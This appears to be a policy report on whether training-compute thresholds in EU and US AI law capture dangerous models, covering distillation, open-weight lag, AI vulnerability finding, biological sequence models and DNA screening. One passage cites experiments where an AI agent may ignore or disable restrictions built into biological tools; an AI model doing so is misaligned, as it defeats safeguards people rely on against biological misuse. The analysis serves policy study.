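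OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 in 2025 than for its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because it focused on post-training a smaller model. A company's best model is therefore not always its largest. Epoch AI expected the drop in compute to be temporary and thought GPT-6 would probably use more.

Training and inference compute can partly replace each other. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites a 2023 estimate by Villalobos and Atkinson that cutting the compute a model needs for each answer by a factor of ten takes ten to a hundred times as much training compute. A developer can also use less compute for training and more for each answer. This suits someone who needs only a few very good answers, as an attacker might, better than a company with a billion users.

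### Distillation

In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". The student can learn to reproduce the probabilities that the teacher assigns to every possible next token, which carry more information than the correct token alone. The developer can also train the student on the teacher's written answers, including its reasoning, without needing access to the teacher's parameters.

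The clearest measurement comes from DistilBERT, a 2019 model much smaller than today's. It kept 97% of the abilities of its teacher, Google's BERT, with 40% fewer parameters and about 3% of the training compute. Epoch AI's essay says that such figures overstate the savings, because they usually leave out the compute used to train the teacher. If a company trains a teacher with 10^26 FLOP and a student with 3 × 10^24, the student falls below both legal thresholds, even though training the two models took 1.03 × 10^26 FLOP.

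Distillation is limited because someone has to train the teacher first. It lets developers copy an existing ability with less compute, but a developer whose largest model used 10^25 operations cannot use it to gain abilities beyond that model's. Zach Harned of the law firm Fenwick explained in *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* that a company could keep a large teacher off the European market and sell only a student trained with fewer than 10^25 operations. The EU could still cover the student on other grounds.

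The teacher may also belong to a competitor. In 2026 Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Claude Fable. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that the model's results support the accusation, because K3 came close to American models on popular benchmarks but did much worse at exploiting software flaws. A student model learns only what its teacher's answers contain, so copying could leave gaps like this. But a developer that copied nothing and neglected computer security would produce the same pattern. Ho also cautioned against attributing all of the Chinese developers' progress to distillation.

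### Choosing the data: Kimi K3.1 Pro

A model's skill in a field depends on how much good material about that field its developer includes in training. Better data may also explain more of the general gain in efficiency than better algorithms do. The researcher Beren Millidge has argued that developers used to train on raw web text and now train on carefully processed text, much of it written by other models and aimed at the tasks the developers care about. Epoch AI's essay calls this argument persuasive but expresses uncertainty about whether the numbers support it.

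To limit misuse, Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, doubling the share of tasks it failed from 9.5% to 19% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). A compute threshold could hardly have separated the two versions, because leaving out one subject changes the number of training operations very little.

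Kimi K3, the previous model, scored 33% on the same test. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as K3 with substantially more post-training, including reinforcement learning in hundreds of fields. So the hacking score rose by 48 points, even after the removal, with no new pre-training. On the company's own test of long coding projects, K3.1 Pro gained only about five points, from 55.95% to 61.2%. The two tests are not directly comparable, but general coding scores would have given a regulator little warning of the jump in hacking.

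More compute went into K3.1 Pro, so the jump does not show that danger can rise without any increase in scale. The model is also large, in the three-trillion-parameter class according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). The evidence for the effect of data alone is the 9.5-point drop on one test that the developer reported.

Moonshot's precaution is also easier to undo than a refusal by a company that keeps its model on its own servers. The weights became public on November 4, so anyone with enough hardware can train the model further on the kind of material that Moonshot left out. It is not known how much that would cost or how much of the lost skill it would restore.

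### How far open-weight models lag

An ability that begins in a few closed models becomes much harder to control once an open-weight model has it. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured in December how long open-weight models take to match closed ones. For each major open-weight release, he counted the time between the first day a publicly available closed model reached the same score on an index of benchmarks and the day the open model's weights became public.

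| Open-weight model | Developer | Days behind when the weights came out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | Amazon | 175 |

The gap grows again while open-weight developers prepare their next release. On December 3, K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model, scoring 337 against 368 for the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2. It was 93 days behind, because Claude Fable 5.1 had reached K3.1 Pro's level in early September.

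Other measurements give similar results. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months in 2026, up from three months in its earlier analysis. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) calculated about 4.4 months from METR's data on the length of tasks AI models can complete. Britain's AI Security Institute estimated four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025. All are shorter than the one to two years that Anderljung and colleagues described in 2023.

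Public benchmarks may make open-weight models look better than they are, because developers can prepare for them, deliberately or not. *How far behind are open models?* found that, across 17 benchmarks, open models lagged by four to six months on those with public questions and eight to ten months on private ones. The gap also depends on the skill. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, found that Kimi K3 was better at exploiting software flaws than any open-weight model available in June, scoring 32% on the ExploitBench benchmark, but American closed models remained well ahead.

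Open-weight models are often very large, so these figures do not show how soon a model below a compute threshold catches up. Llama 3.1 405B, which was 71 days behind, used almost four times the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations. At Ho's best guess of a tenfold yearly gain, a developer would need about a year before they could train a capability that first took 10^26 operations with 10^25. An ability may therefore be available to download much sooner than it can be trained with little compute. However, companies test their models before release, so they may know about a new ability earlier than Raschka's dates suggest.

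### Can small models repeat Claude Mythos Preview's findings?

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in widely used software. Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations, so they could start securing important systems before similar models became widely available. If small models could already do the same work, that plan would have come too late, and a threshold based on size would fail to cover them.

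Stanislav Fort of AISLE, a company that sells an AI system for finding and fixing software flaws, tested this within days. He took flaws that Anthropic had publicised, extracted the relevant code and showed it to eight small or cheap models, most of them open-weight. Fort reported in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that all eight spotted a serious flaw in the operating system FreeBSD, including the smallest, which uses only 3.6 billion parameters on each token. For a subtler flaw in another operating system, OpenBSD, only one model recovered the full explanation, and another recovered part of it.

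After a reader asked about false alarms, Fort showed six of the models both the flawed FreeBSD code and the repaired version, three times each. They found the flaw every time. But in 12 of the 18 trials with repaired code, they reported a flaw that was no longer there, and only one model, GPT-OSS-120b, got all its answers right. If ordinary code produced false alarms at the same rate, a search through 1,000 pieces of code with one real flaw would also produce about 666 false alarms. The rate for ordinary code may be lower, because repaired code still resembles the flawed original.

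News reports overstated the results. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* said that small open models could "hunt" the same bugs, but Fort had already selected the vulnerable code for them. A security tester's review, *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, makes this its main objection. Anthropic had given Mythos a whole program and a brief request to find a flaw, whereas Fort's models received the right passage, an explanation of its role and, for OpenBSD, a hint about which calculation to examine. The review also notes AISLE's commercial interest. Fort asked the models to reason about attacks but not to build any, and agreed that the experiments did not show open models finding and exploiting such flaws on their own.

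Semgrep, which also sells tools for checking code, ran a harder version of the test. It gave five models the entire file and eight attempts each to find the vulnerability. Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* reports that none gave a completely correct answer on the OpenBSD flaw. The closest, Qwen 3.6-plus, pointed to the right function in all eight attempts but made it the main finding only once. Because three of the five were leading closed models of the time, the test is good evidence that Mythos was better than earlier models, but it provides little evidence about whether small models are worse than large ones.

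Fort replied that AISLE's complete system found six more flaws in curl, a very thoroughly checked program for transferring data, after Mythos had found one. This supports his view that the tools and expertise around a model matter as much as the model. But the result doesn't show how much the small models contributed, because AISLE uses a range of models. Mythos had done much better on the web browser Firefox, where it accounted for 271 of the 423 security flaws the developers fixed in April. It also stood out in building attacks, taking full control of the target for 16 to 18 of 41 flaws on ExploitBench, compared with one or two for GPT-5.5.

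By October, an open-weight model could also build some working attacks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a test in which GLM 5.3 built working attacks for roughly $1,000 each from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. This was easier than Mythos's task, since a published fix reveals where the flaw is. The skill was still useful to attackers, and it had taken about six months to reach a model that anyone can download.

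### What large models gain from the same methods

Larger models benefit from the same methods, as Heim and Koessler pointed out. Suppose a leading company trains with 10^26 operations this year and efficiency improves tenfold by next year. A rival with 10^25 operations could then match this year's leader. But training compute at the frontier has been growing about fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI, so by then the leader would be using the same improved methods with 5 × 10^26 operations, 50 times as many as its rival.

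Large models may gain more from better methods than small ones do. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared modern Transformers with LSTMs at different sizes. At 10^15 operations the Transformer needed 6.3 times less compute for the same result, and at 3 × 10^16 it needed 26 times less. If the trend continued to 10^23, it would need over 20,000 times less. Much of the measured progress would then come from using a few good ideas at larger scale, and a developer with a small budget would benefit far less than the averages suggest. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats this bias towards large scales as established, but adds that researchers who could not get more compute might develop methods better suited to small training runs.

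The experiments were too limited to justify the word "established." The largest used about 10^18 operations, one ten-millionth of the EU threshold, and none tested improvements in data or post-training. Epoch AI's essay treats the result as important evidence but points out that capabilities rose in the year before February 2026 without much growth in training compute, a pattern that better data explains more easily.

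The case for testing large models first is strongest when small models get their abilities from large ones. A distilled model needs an existing model to learn from, and DeepSeek-R1, the Kimi models and GLM 5.3 all came out after closed models with similar skills. Testing the leading models now gives a few months' early warning about open-weight models. The Decoder reported that Britain's AI Security Institute called the growing hacking skills of open models "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

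No study has settled how fast post-training is improving, because developers publish too little about the compute they spend on it. Researchers also haven't established how fast the compute needed for a specifically dangerous skill is falling. The estimates above rest on general benchmarks, and K3.1 Pro's hacking score moved very differently from its coding score. Another unknown is how much progress small models would make without stronger models to learn from. Some researchers tried to exclude distilled models from their data and still found rapid gains, but they could not always tell which models had learned from others' outputs. An experiment could separate these effects by training models of several sizes with and without a teacher, and with and without material from a dangerous field. It would then test whether each model could carry out a whole task unaided. Until someone does this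 near the legal thresholds, it will remain unclear whether a model below them could be the first to acquire a dangerous general-purpose skill.

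## 2023 to 2026: specialised biological models, the main test of the general-purpose restriction

Testing the largest language models first can give early warning about smaller ones that learn from them. It reveals much less about a model trained on DNA or protein sequences, which gets its skills from that data and does work that a chatbot cannot do alone. Smith, Rose and colleagues describe such biological tools as narrow but highly capable in *How the UK Government should address the misuse risk*, a paper from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. These tools are the usual example of the small, specialised and possibly dangerous systems that Governor Newsom mentioned when he vetoed SB 1047.

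### How sequence models differ from chatbots

Biologists write a protein as a string of letters, one for each amino acid, and DNA as a string drawn from four letters. A sequence model treats these letters as tokens and learns to predict missing or upcoming ones, much as a language model does with words. Many sequence models use the same Transformer design as ChatGPT. A model trained on proteins learns patterns that indicate which changes a protein tolerates and which would stop it working. Developers can then adapt the model to predict a protein's shape or to propose new proteins.

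A chatbot can explain a laboratory method to a beginner in ordinary language, whereas a sequence model usually returns a sequence, a structure or a score that the user has to know how to use. In *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, Halstead wrote that chatbots might help novices do what experts can already do, while a few biological tools might help experts create something worse than any known pathogen. Halstead thought that most biological tools posed limited risks.

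Some of these designs have worked in the laboratory. Zakaria (2026), in *Global Risk Index*, describes an experiment in which researchers used AI models to design whole genomes for bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. The viruses they built from the designs killed bacteria. Bacteriophages do not infect people, so the experiment is good evidence that a model can design a working virus but much weaker evidence that one can design a human pathogen.

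Developers intend specialised biological models for vaccines, cancer treatments and basic research, so judging the models by their intended use would miss the danger. It would also have missed the danger of the drug-discovery system that proposed toxic molecules.

### The threshold of 10^23 operations

Executive Order 14110 made the one early exception to the general-purpose rule. Its reporting duties applied above 10^26 operations for most models, but the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23, for any model trained "using primarily biological sequence data".

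In early 2024 Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* compared nearly a hundred models with this threshold. Only one protein model clearly exceeded it: xTrimoPGLM-100B, which has 100 billion parameters and learned from a trillion tokens of protein data. The usual formula gives:

6 × 10^11 × 10^12 = 6 × 10^23 FLOP

More than a dozen other models were within a factor of ten of the threshold. Researchers at Tsinghua University and the Chinese company BioMap had built xTrimoPGLM-100B, so an American reporting duty would probably have been hard to enforce against them.

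Halstead later listed three publicly known models above 10^23, adding the protein model ESM3 and the scientific language model Galactica. Epoch AI thought the lower threshold probably did not apply to Galactica, because its training data included biological databases but was mostly text.

The word "primarily" left a larger gap. A general-purpose model trained with 10^25 operations typically learns from about ten trillion tokens. Epoch AI estimated that public databases held about seven billion distinct protein sequences. If these average 250 amino acids and each amino acid counts as a token, they total 1.75 trillion tokens, less than a fifth of the model's training data. A developer could therefore have trained such a model on every known protein without having to report it, even if its abilities matched those of a purely biological model that had to be reported. Its data would not be primarily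 biological, and it would fall short of 10^26 operations.

Evo 2, a DNA model, appeared in February 2025, the month after President Trump revoked the order. According to *Genomic language models could transform medicine but not yet*, it has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion base pairs, the units of DNA. If each base pair counts as a token, training took about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP. Llama 3.1 405B used about 17 times as much compute, although the article likens Evo 2's scale to that of the leading text models.

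| Model | Main training data | Training compute (FLOP) | Compared with the 10^23 threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Galactica-120B | Scientific text | More than 10^23 | Above, but probably exempt |
| xTrimoPGLM-100B | Proteins | 6 × 10^23 | 6 times |
| ESM3-large | Proteins | About 10^24 | 10 times |
| Evo 2 | DNA | About 2.2 × 10^24 | 22 times |

All four models are below the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and Evo 2 used about a forty-fifth of the compute at which California's current frontier law starts to apply.

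### Whether compute predicts danger in biology

Heim and Koessler proposed two conditions for any field-specific compute threshold. More compute should reliably make models in the field more capable and therefore riskier, and the threshold should not cover too many developers. They were unsure whether biology met either condition.

The evidence that biological models improve with scale is mixed. Protein language models have improved with size, and xTrimoPGLM-100B beat the smaller ESM2-15B on most benchmarks. But *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (Teran, 2026) found that purpose-built tools still outperformed large biological models on specific tasks. In a November 2025 benchmarking study, specialised models predicted gene activity better than general DNA models did, although further training might close the gap. Large biological models also struggled to predict the effects of mutations in viruses, one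 of the skills that concern security researchers.

Epoch AI found that the top protein language models use about ten times as much training compute as the top specialised tools. A compute threshold high enough to cover only the largest biological language models would therefore miss the best specialised tools.

Heim and Koessler think data quality matters more for biological models than for chatbots. The data set developers use most often, the Protein Data Bank, held only about 213,000 structures in early 2024. Scientists determined each one by experiment, and the collection grows by about 6.5% a year. A laboratory with unusually good measurements could improve its model a great deal without using much more compute.

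Growth in compute has also slowed. Epoch AI's 2024 analysis found that training compute for biological sequence models had risen eight- to tenfold a year over six years. Villalobos and Atanasov reviewed more than 360 models in *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage* and found that scaling was rapid from 2017 to 2021 but then slowed markedly. Evo 2 is consistent with this slowdown, since it appeared 19 months after xTrimoPGLM-100B finished training and used less than four times as much compute.

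Many laboratories could afford a training run at the threshold. At the price Heim and Koessler assumed for large language models, 10^23 operations would cost about $70,000. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* estimates that a run ten times that size costs in the high millions of dollars, which implies several hundred thousand for 10^23. Inefficient training may explain part of the difference. The xTrimoPGLM-100B team used 768 Nvidia A100 chips for more than five months, and if the chips ran throughout, they achieved less than a fifth of their rated speed.

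Heim and Koessler estimated that biological tools need about a hundredth as much compute as general-purpose models. A threshold low enough to cover most of these tools would therefore affect many universities, whereas tests were originally limited to frontier models partly because the companies developing them could afford the testing.

A training compute threshold of 10^23 operations would still identify ESM3 and Evo 2, two of the most broadly capable biological models, before their training ended. But it would be a poor way to find the most dangerous tools, because Epoch AI, in a later review, considers compute a minor constraint on biological models and possibly even less relevant to their potential for misuse.

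### Surveys of biological tools

RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience tried to identify risky tools directly. Their Global Risk Index, which Zakaria presented in January 2026, began with 1,131 tools in eight categories. A literature search found 890, experts suggested 196 and a targeted search added 45. They shortlisted 367 that might have leading capabilities, then chose 57 of these to represent different tasks and designs. They scored the 57 on capabilities relevant to misuse and on how mature and available they were.

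RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* rated 13 of the 57 tools red, the highest level of concern, and 15 amber. The other 29 needed no immediate action. More than 60% of the red tools were open source, so their developers cannot recall them.

The 57 tools were not a random sample, so the result does not mean that a quarter of all biological tools are dangerous. The 13 red tools make up about 1% of the original 1,131, though nobody scored the other 1,074 in the same way. Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues point out in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* that the ratings do not include the tools' names. Outsiders therefore cannot check how many of the 13 used more than 10^23 operations, which would be the most direct test of the old threshold.

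Epoch AI later reviewed what developers do about the risks. Its researchers searched three academic databases for models released since September 2024 and found about 34,000 candidate papers. They used language models to screen the papers and extract the details of 1,196 AI models, including frontier language models. People then checked the 72 most notable entries and every claim of a safeguard.

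Only 2.5% of the models had a documented risk assessment, and 2.3% had a test for dangerous abilities. About 95% of the frontier language models had safeguards, compared with 1.4% of the other models. Evo 2 was among the few biological models whose developers reported assessing and testing for risks before release.

These figures cover only what developers wrote down, and many of the tools probably need no safeguards. The review also has little information about models that drug companies keep to themselves. Still, the review is strong evidence that the testing now routine for frontier language models has not spread to biological models. Universities build most of the published models, and about one in five is an adaptation of an existing model. The ESM-2 family is the base for 58 of these adaptations, although its largest version was trained with fewer than 10^23 operations.

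Making all these developers run the tests that Anthropic runs would carry its own risk. A chatbot's testers mostly check whether it passes on dangerous knowledge that experts already have. Halstead warned that testing a biological tool could mean producing a dangerous design that nobody had before, then building it to see whether it worked. To limit this risk, Halstead proposed that governments first review the published literature for signs of dangerous capabilities and keep the results private.

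The Global Risk Index shows that such a review can narrow more than a thousand tools to a short list for closer study. RAND now plans to update the index continuously, with software that finds new tools and a calculator that lets developers assess their own. The updated index would be a better filter than compute for published tools. But a compute threshold can apply before training starts, while a literature review can cover a tool only after a paper describes it, when anyone may already be able to download it.

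### Expert users and AI agents

One argument for leaving biological tools out of the rules is that they do little by themselves. Halstead thought novices were unlikely to use them successfully because they require knowledge of both biology and programming. Experts who can use them still have to do difficult laboratory work. CSET's *AI and Biorisk* warns that focusing only on AI may distract from basic weaknesses in biosecurity that exist regardless of AI.

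This is a good reason to doubt that a biological tool would turn an amateur into an attacker, but a weaker reason to doubt that it would help a state programme or a well-funded group that already employs biologists. Halstead thought that AI might increase the risk by making sophisticated actors more capable, even if it could not yet help novices.

A general-purpose model might also supply the missing expertise. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) tested seven leading language models as agents, meaning they could browse the web or run software. Many scored about 80% when asked which tool suited a given function, but all did worse when the question described a realistic research scenario. The agents could also operate two biological tools on simple tasks, but most could not do so consistently, and they often failed by mishandling data.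 Adding biological detail to the instructions did not reliably help.

The experiment tested agents on the first steps of a long process, so it does not show how much a novice would gain. Models that companies keep on their own servers also refused many of the riskier requests, but someone using an open-weight model could remove such refusals.

Teran reported in spring 2026 that coding agents had made the software behind biological tools more accessible, but that automated laboratories could still handle only specific workflows. In April OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind, a language model for biology that approved customers can connect to more than 50 scientific tools and data sources. Products like this make it harder to distinguish general-purpose models from specialised ones.

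The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for developers of advanced AI, wants testers to examine agents and biological tools together. Its *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) also cites experiments suggesting that restrictions built into a tool are not enough, because an agent may ignore or disable them. Both points favour testing general-purpose models first, since one well-protected agent can refuse to operate many tools. An agent's refusal does not stop an expert who runs a tool directly, so the general-purpose restriction addresses the danger from novices much better than the danger from experts.

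### Controls on data and DNA orders

If biological models are limited more by good data than by compute, controlling the data may work better than counting training operations. The developers of Evo 2 and of the open version of ESM3 left certain viral sequences out of the training data. Governments could also restrict the most sensitive new data sets. CSET's *Breaking Down the Biden AI EO* notes that the US government owns or helps to fund many of the largest databases. In August 2026 a RAND report recommended protecting both biological tools and data sets, according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026).

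Data controls have two weaknesses. Billions of sequences are already public, and users can retrain a downloaded model on whatever its developer left out, as with Kimi K3.1 Pro. The Frontier Model Forum expects AI agents to make this retraining easier. Controls would therefore be more effective for new, unpublished data than for existing databases. Access to the finished tools can also be limited. NTI's *Safeguarding against global catastrophe* describes a system that would match access to a tool's risk and check that users are legitimate. The system would have to begin before a tool's release, which conflicts with biology's strong tradition of open science.

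Another approach is to control the step from a computer design to physical material. Many researchers order DNA from specialist companies, some of which check each order against lists of dangerous organisms. Halstead wanted governments to make this screening mandatory. The requirement would apply whether the customer used a chatbot, a biological model or no AI at all. It would place duties on DNA suppliers rather than on hundreds of university laboratories.

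Screening has gaps too. Zakaria reports that Microsoft researchers found existing software could miss harmful sequences redesigned by AI, and that this finding led to better detection methods. The Frontier Model Forum says upgraded software catches some of these sequences but will need continual updates. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* therefore proposes judging orders by what a sequence would do as well as by its resemblance to sequences on a list. This would require good models of biological function, so the kind of AI tools used to redesign harmful sequences may also help detect them.

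There is a better case for starting with screening than with any compute threshold for biology, because screening does not require a regulator to guess which of a thousand tools is dangerous. But it only works if customers cannot go to a supplier that does not screen. Testing the few most worrying tools would still be useful, since screeners could use the results to decide what to look for.

### The law in December 2026

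Neither the United States nor the EU has a rule in force that clearly requires developers of specialised biological models to test them for extreme risks. Manlangit and colleagues found that nothing equivalent replaced Executive Order 14110 at the federal level. An order that Trump signed on June 2, 2026 lets developers give the government 30 days to review a model before release, but the review is voluntary and meant for frontier models, according to the biosecurity newsletter *Five Things* (2026). California's threshold of 10^26 operations is far above the compute used to train any of the biological models in the table.

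The EU's AI Act lists biological sequences among the types of data that the Commission may consider when it designates a model as posing systemic risk, but the model must first count as general-purpose. Hopkins (2025), in *Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe’s AI Law*, explains that the Commission's guidelines normally require more than 10^23 operations in training and the ability to generate language, or to generate images or video from text. ESM3-large exceeds the compute threshold but generates proteins, so it would not normally count as general-purpose.

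Hopkins suggested that the EU's AI Office could treat protein and DNA sequences as languages. It could also use an exception in the guidelines for models that perform an unusually wide range of tasks. Either approach would bring the broadest biological models under the Act, but ESM3-large, trained with about 10^24 operations, would still be below the threshold at which the Act presumes systemic risk. Its developer would have to document the model, but would have to test it for extreme risks only if the Commission designated it as posing systemic risk. A narrow tool with one dangerous capability would probably remain outside the Act under either approach.

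The Act can apply to a language model that also has strong biological skills, because such a model is general-purpose. Britain had no requirements for biological tools when Halstead reviewed its rules, although its AI Safety Institute was studying the tools.

Mandatory DNA screening has come closer to becoming law in the United States. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill on February 4, 2026 that would replace a voluntary system by requiring suppliers to screen orders and verify their customers. Analysts cited by Teran worried that the bill relied too heavily on matching known sequences. In June, supporters were still campaigning for mandatory screening in an open letter.

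## 2025 to 2026: how laws define generality, count compute and add company size

Between July 2025 and July 2026, lawmakers and regulators settled most of the wording that determines which models are general-purpose and how their compute is counted. Under this wording, the AI Act's coverage of a protein model such as ESM3-large depends partly on what kind of output the model produces, while California's coverage of a distilled chatbot depends on whose computing counts towards its total. Lawmakers and regulators also had to decide who is responsible for a model that two companies have trained. Three American states added a second threshold based on company size.

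### The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model

Article 3 of the AI Act defines a general-purpose model as one that "displays significant generality", that can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", and that other developers can build into a variety of products. The definition applies however the provider sells or releases the model, but it excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release.

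The Act does not specify how many tasks are enough or how well the model must do them. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), adopted two weeks before the duties took effect, supply a test that is easier to apply. The Commission thought it impossible to list the required abilities precisely, because general-purpose models have such varied uses. It normally treats a model as general-purpose if both of these are true:

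1. Training used more than 10^23 operations.
2. The model can generate language, as text or speech, or can generate images or video from text.

The 10^23 figure has a clearer origin than 10^25 or 10^26. According to the Act's introductory text, models with at least a billion parameters and a large amount of training data should count as general. The Commission estimated the training compute of eight widely used models with between 600 million and 3.8 billion parameters. The estimates ranged from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 operations, and only one was below 10^23. It was for the largest model, which was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, compared with 36 trillion for the smallest.

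The calculation shows how much compute a small commercial language model typically needs, not how many tasks it can do. The result also depended on which models the Commission included. Its consultation draft had proposed 10^22, according to Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. The Commission then dropped several models that universities and non-profit groups had built for research, because it did not think the Act should cover such models.

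The second condition is based on the idea that language lets a model communicate, store knowledge and reason. The European Commission thought no other kind of output gave a model such a wide range of abilities. It also included models that make images or video from text because their output can serve many purposes, although it considered these models narrower.

A model that meets both conditions can still fall outside the definition if it does only a few things well, and a model that misses one can fall inside if it is unusually versatile. DLA Piper's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) criticised the Commission for leaving "significant generality" undefined. The criticism is fair for models near the boundary, since both exceptions depend on that phrase. The Commission has said it may use benchmarks in future.

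The Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, although they do not bind companies and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The 10^23 figure was still current at the end of July 2026, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026). A package of amendments that began to apply that month postponed the rules for high-risk uses of AI, but Mayer Brown lists no change to the definition of a general-purpose model.

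### Large models that are too narrow

The Commission illustrated the first exception with models trained on 10^24 operations, ten times its threshold. Systems that only transcribe speech, read text aloud or compose songs with lyrics meet both conditions because they produce language, but the Commission would still exclude them because each does a narrow set of tasks. A chess program or a weather model is also narrow, and it fails the second condition too because it generates no language and no images or video from text.

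The Commission treated a model that sharpens images as meeting both conditions, then excluded it as too narrow. This example fits the test badly, because such a model starts from an image and the only images the test mentions are those made from text. The model is excluded either way.

These are easy cases. A language model trained mainly on biology papers or a robot controller that follows spoken instructions would be harder to classify, and the guidelines discuss neither. Under the guidelines, the exception depends on what the model can do, so a developer could not avoid the Act by selling a versatile language model purely as a customer-service tool.

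This test does not depend on how dangerous a model is. A model that only predicts the weather and a model that only designs toxins would both fall outside the general-purpose rules, because neither is general. The definition therefore writes the conclusion of the 2023 argument into law, but not its premise that other rules already deal with dangerous specialised models.

### California's "foundation model"

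Governor Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. The text appears in AGORA's database of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The law covers "foundation models" trained with more than 10^26 operations. It defines a foundation model as one that is trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output, and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks.

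The second condition concerns the developer's intention, whereas the EU definition concerns the model's abilities. If a company designed a model purely for chemistry and it turned out to be good at many other things, the EU could cover it, but in California the company could argue that it never designed the model for generality. The California law also does not define "broad" or give examples like the Commission's.

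This ambiguity rarely matters at 10^26 operations, because the largest specialised models have used far less compute. It would matter if a company trained a driving or robotics model at that scale.

California's legislature wrote in its findings that it wanted to follow the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". It acknowledged that the models its definition leaves out, those from smaller companies or behind the frontier, might pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and might then need further legislation. Newsom had made much the same point in his 2024 veto, but the legislature treated it as a reason to return to the subject later.

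### What counts towards the total

The usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token covers a single training run. Developers now do much more work beyond that run, so a law has to specify which work to include. Under SB 53, the total includes the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. The law does not mention synthetic data, which is training material generated by a model.

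For the EU's 10^25 threshold, the European Commission asks providers to count all the computing that contributed to the model's capabilities. It gives these examples:

| What the computing was used for | Does it count? |
|---|---|
| Any training that directly updates the model's parameters | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is not public, including data later discarded | Yes |
| Training other models whose parameters the developer merged into this one | Yes |
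| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Evaluations and red teaming | No |
| Experiments that improved the model only by teaching researchers something | No |
| Training the teacher of a distilled model | No |
| Training a reward model, which scores answers during reinforcement learning | No |

Reinforcement learning counts towards the compute total because it updates the model's parameters. Under the general rule, the compute used to generate the model's answers during this training should also count, because the model could not learn without them. Discarded data counts too, so a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten must count the compute used to generate all 100. Excluding evaluations is sensible because counting them would give a developer close to the threshold a reason to test less.

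A narrower count applies to the 10^23 threshold for generality. There the provider includes only the computing that directly updated the parameters.

A provider can use the parameter formula or work from its hardware records:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L is how long they ran in seconds, H is each chip's maximum speed in operations per second, and U is the fraction of that speed they achieved. One of the Commission's eight models, an image generator, took 200,000 chip-hours, or 7.2 × 10^8 chip-seconds. The Commission assumed a maximum speed of 3 × 10^14 and half of that in practice:

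(7.2 × 10^8) × (3 × 10^14) × 0.5 ≈ 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP

All operations count equally, whatever their numerical precision, so a developer cannot lower its total by using lower-precision numbers. The Commission accepts estimates that the provider believes are accurate within 30%. A developer that reports 8 × 10^24 operations in good faith might therefore have used 1.04 × 10^25, which is over the threshold.

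Providers must make the estimate before the main training run begins. If it is below 10^25, they must still track the compute they use for as long as they develop the model. This matters more as companies spend more on post-training, because a model can cross the threshold long after its first release.

### Distilled models

The teacher's training is the most important exclusion in the EU's list. Suppose a company trains a teacher with 10^26 operations and then a student with 50 billion parameters on ten trillion tokens. The student's own training takes 3 × 10^24 operations. If the teacher uses 400 billion parameters on each token and wrote one trillion of the student's ten trillion tokens, writing them took:

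2 × (4 × 10^11) × 10^12 = 8 × 10^23 FLOP

If those tokens are not public, the student's total is 3.8 × 10^24 operations, well below 10^25. But if the teacher generated ten trillion tokens and the company kept only the best tenth, generating all ten trillion would take 8 × 10^24 operations, and the total would rise to 1.1 × 10^25. The same student could fall on either side of the threshold depending on how many tokens the company discarded. A company that trained its student on a competitor's outputs might not know how large the teacher was.

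Another part of the guidelines may close this gap for companies that distil their own models. The European Commission treats everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run as the same model. It does so because distillation and similar techniques make it hard to distinguish one model from another. DLA Piper takes the guidelines to mean that smaller variants of a covered model remain covered.

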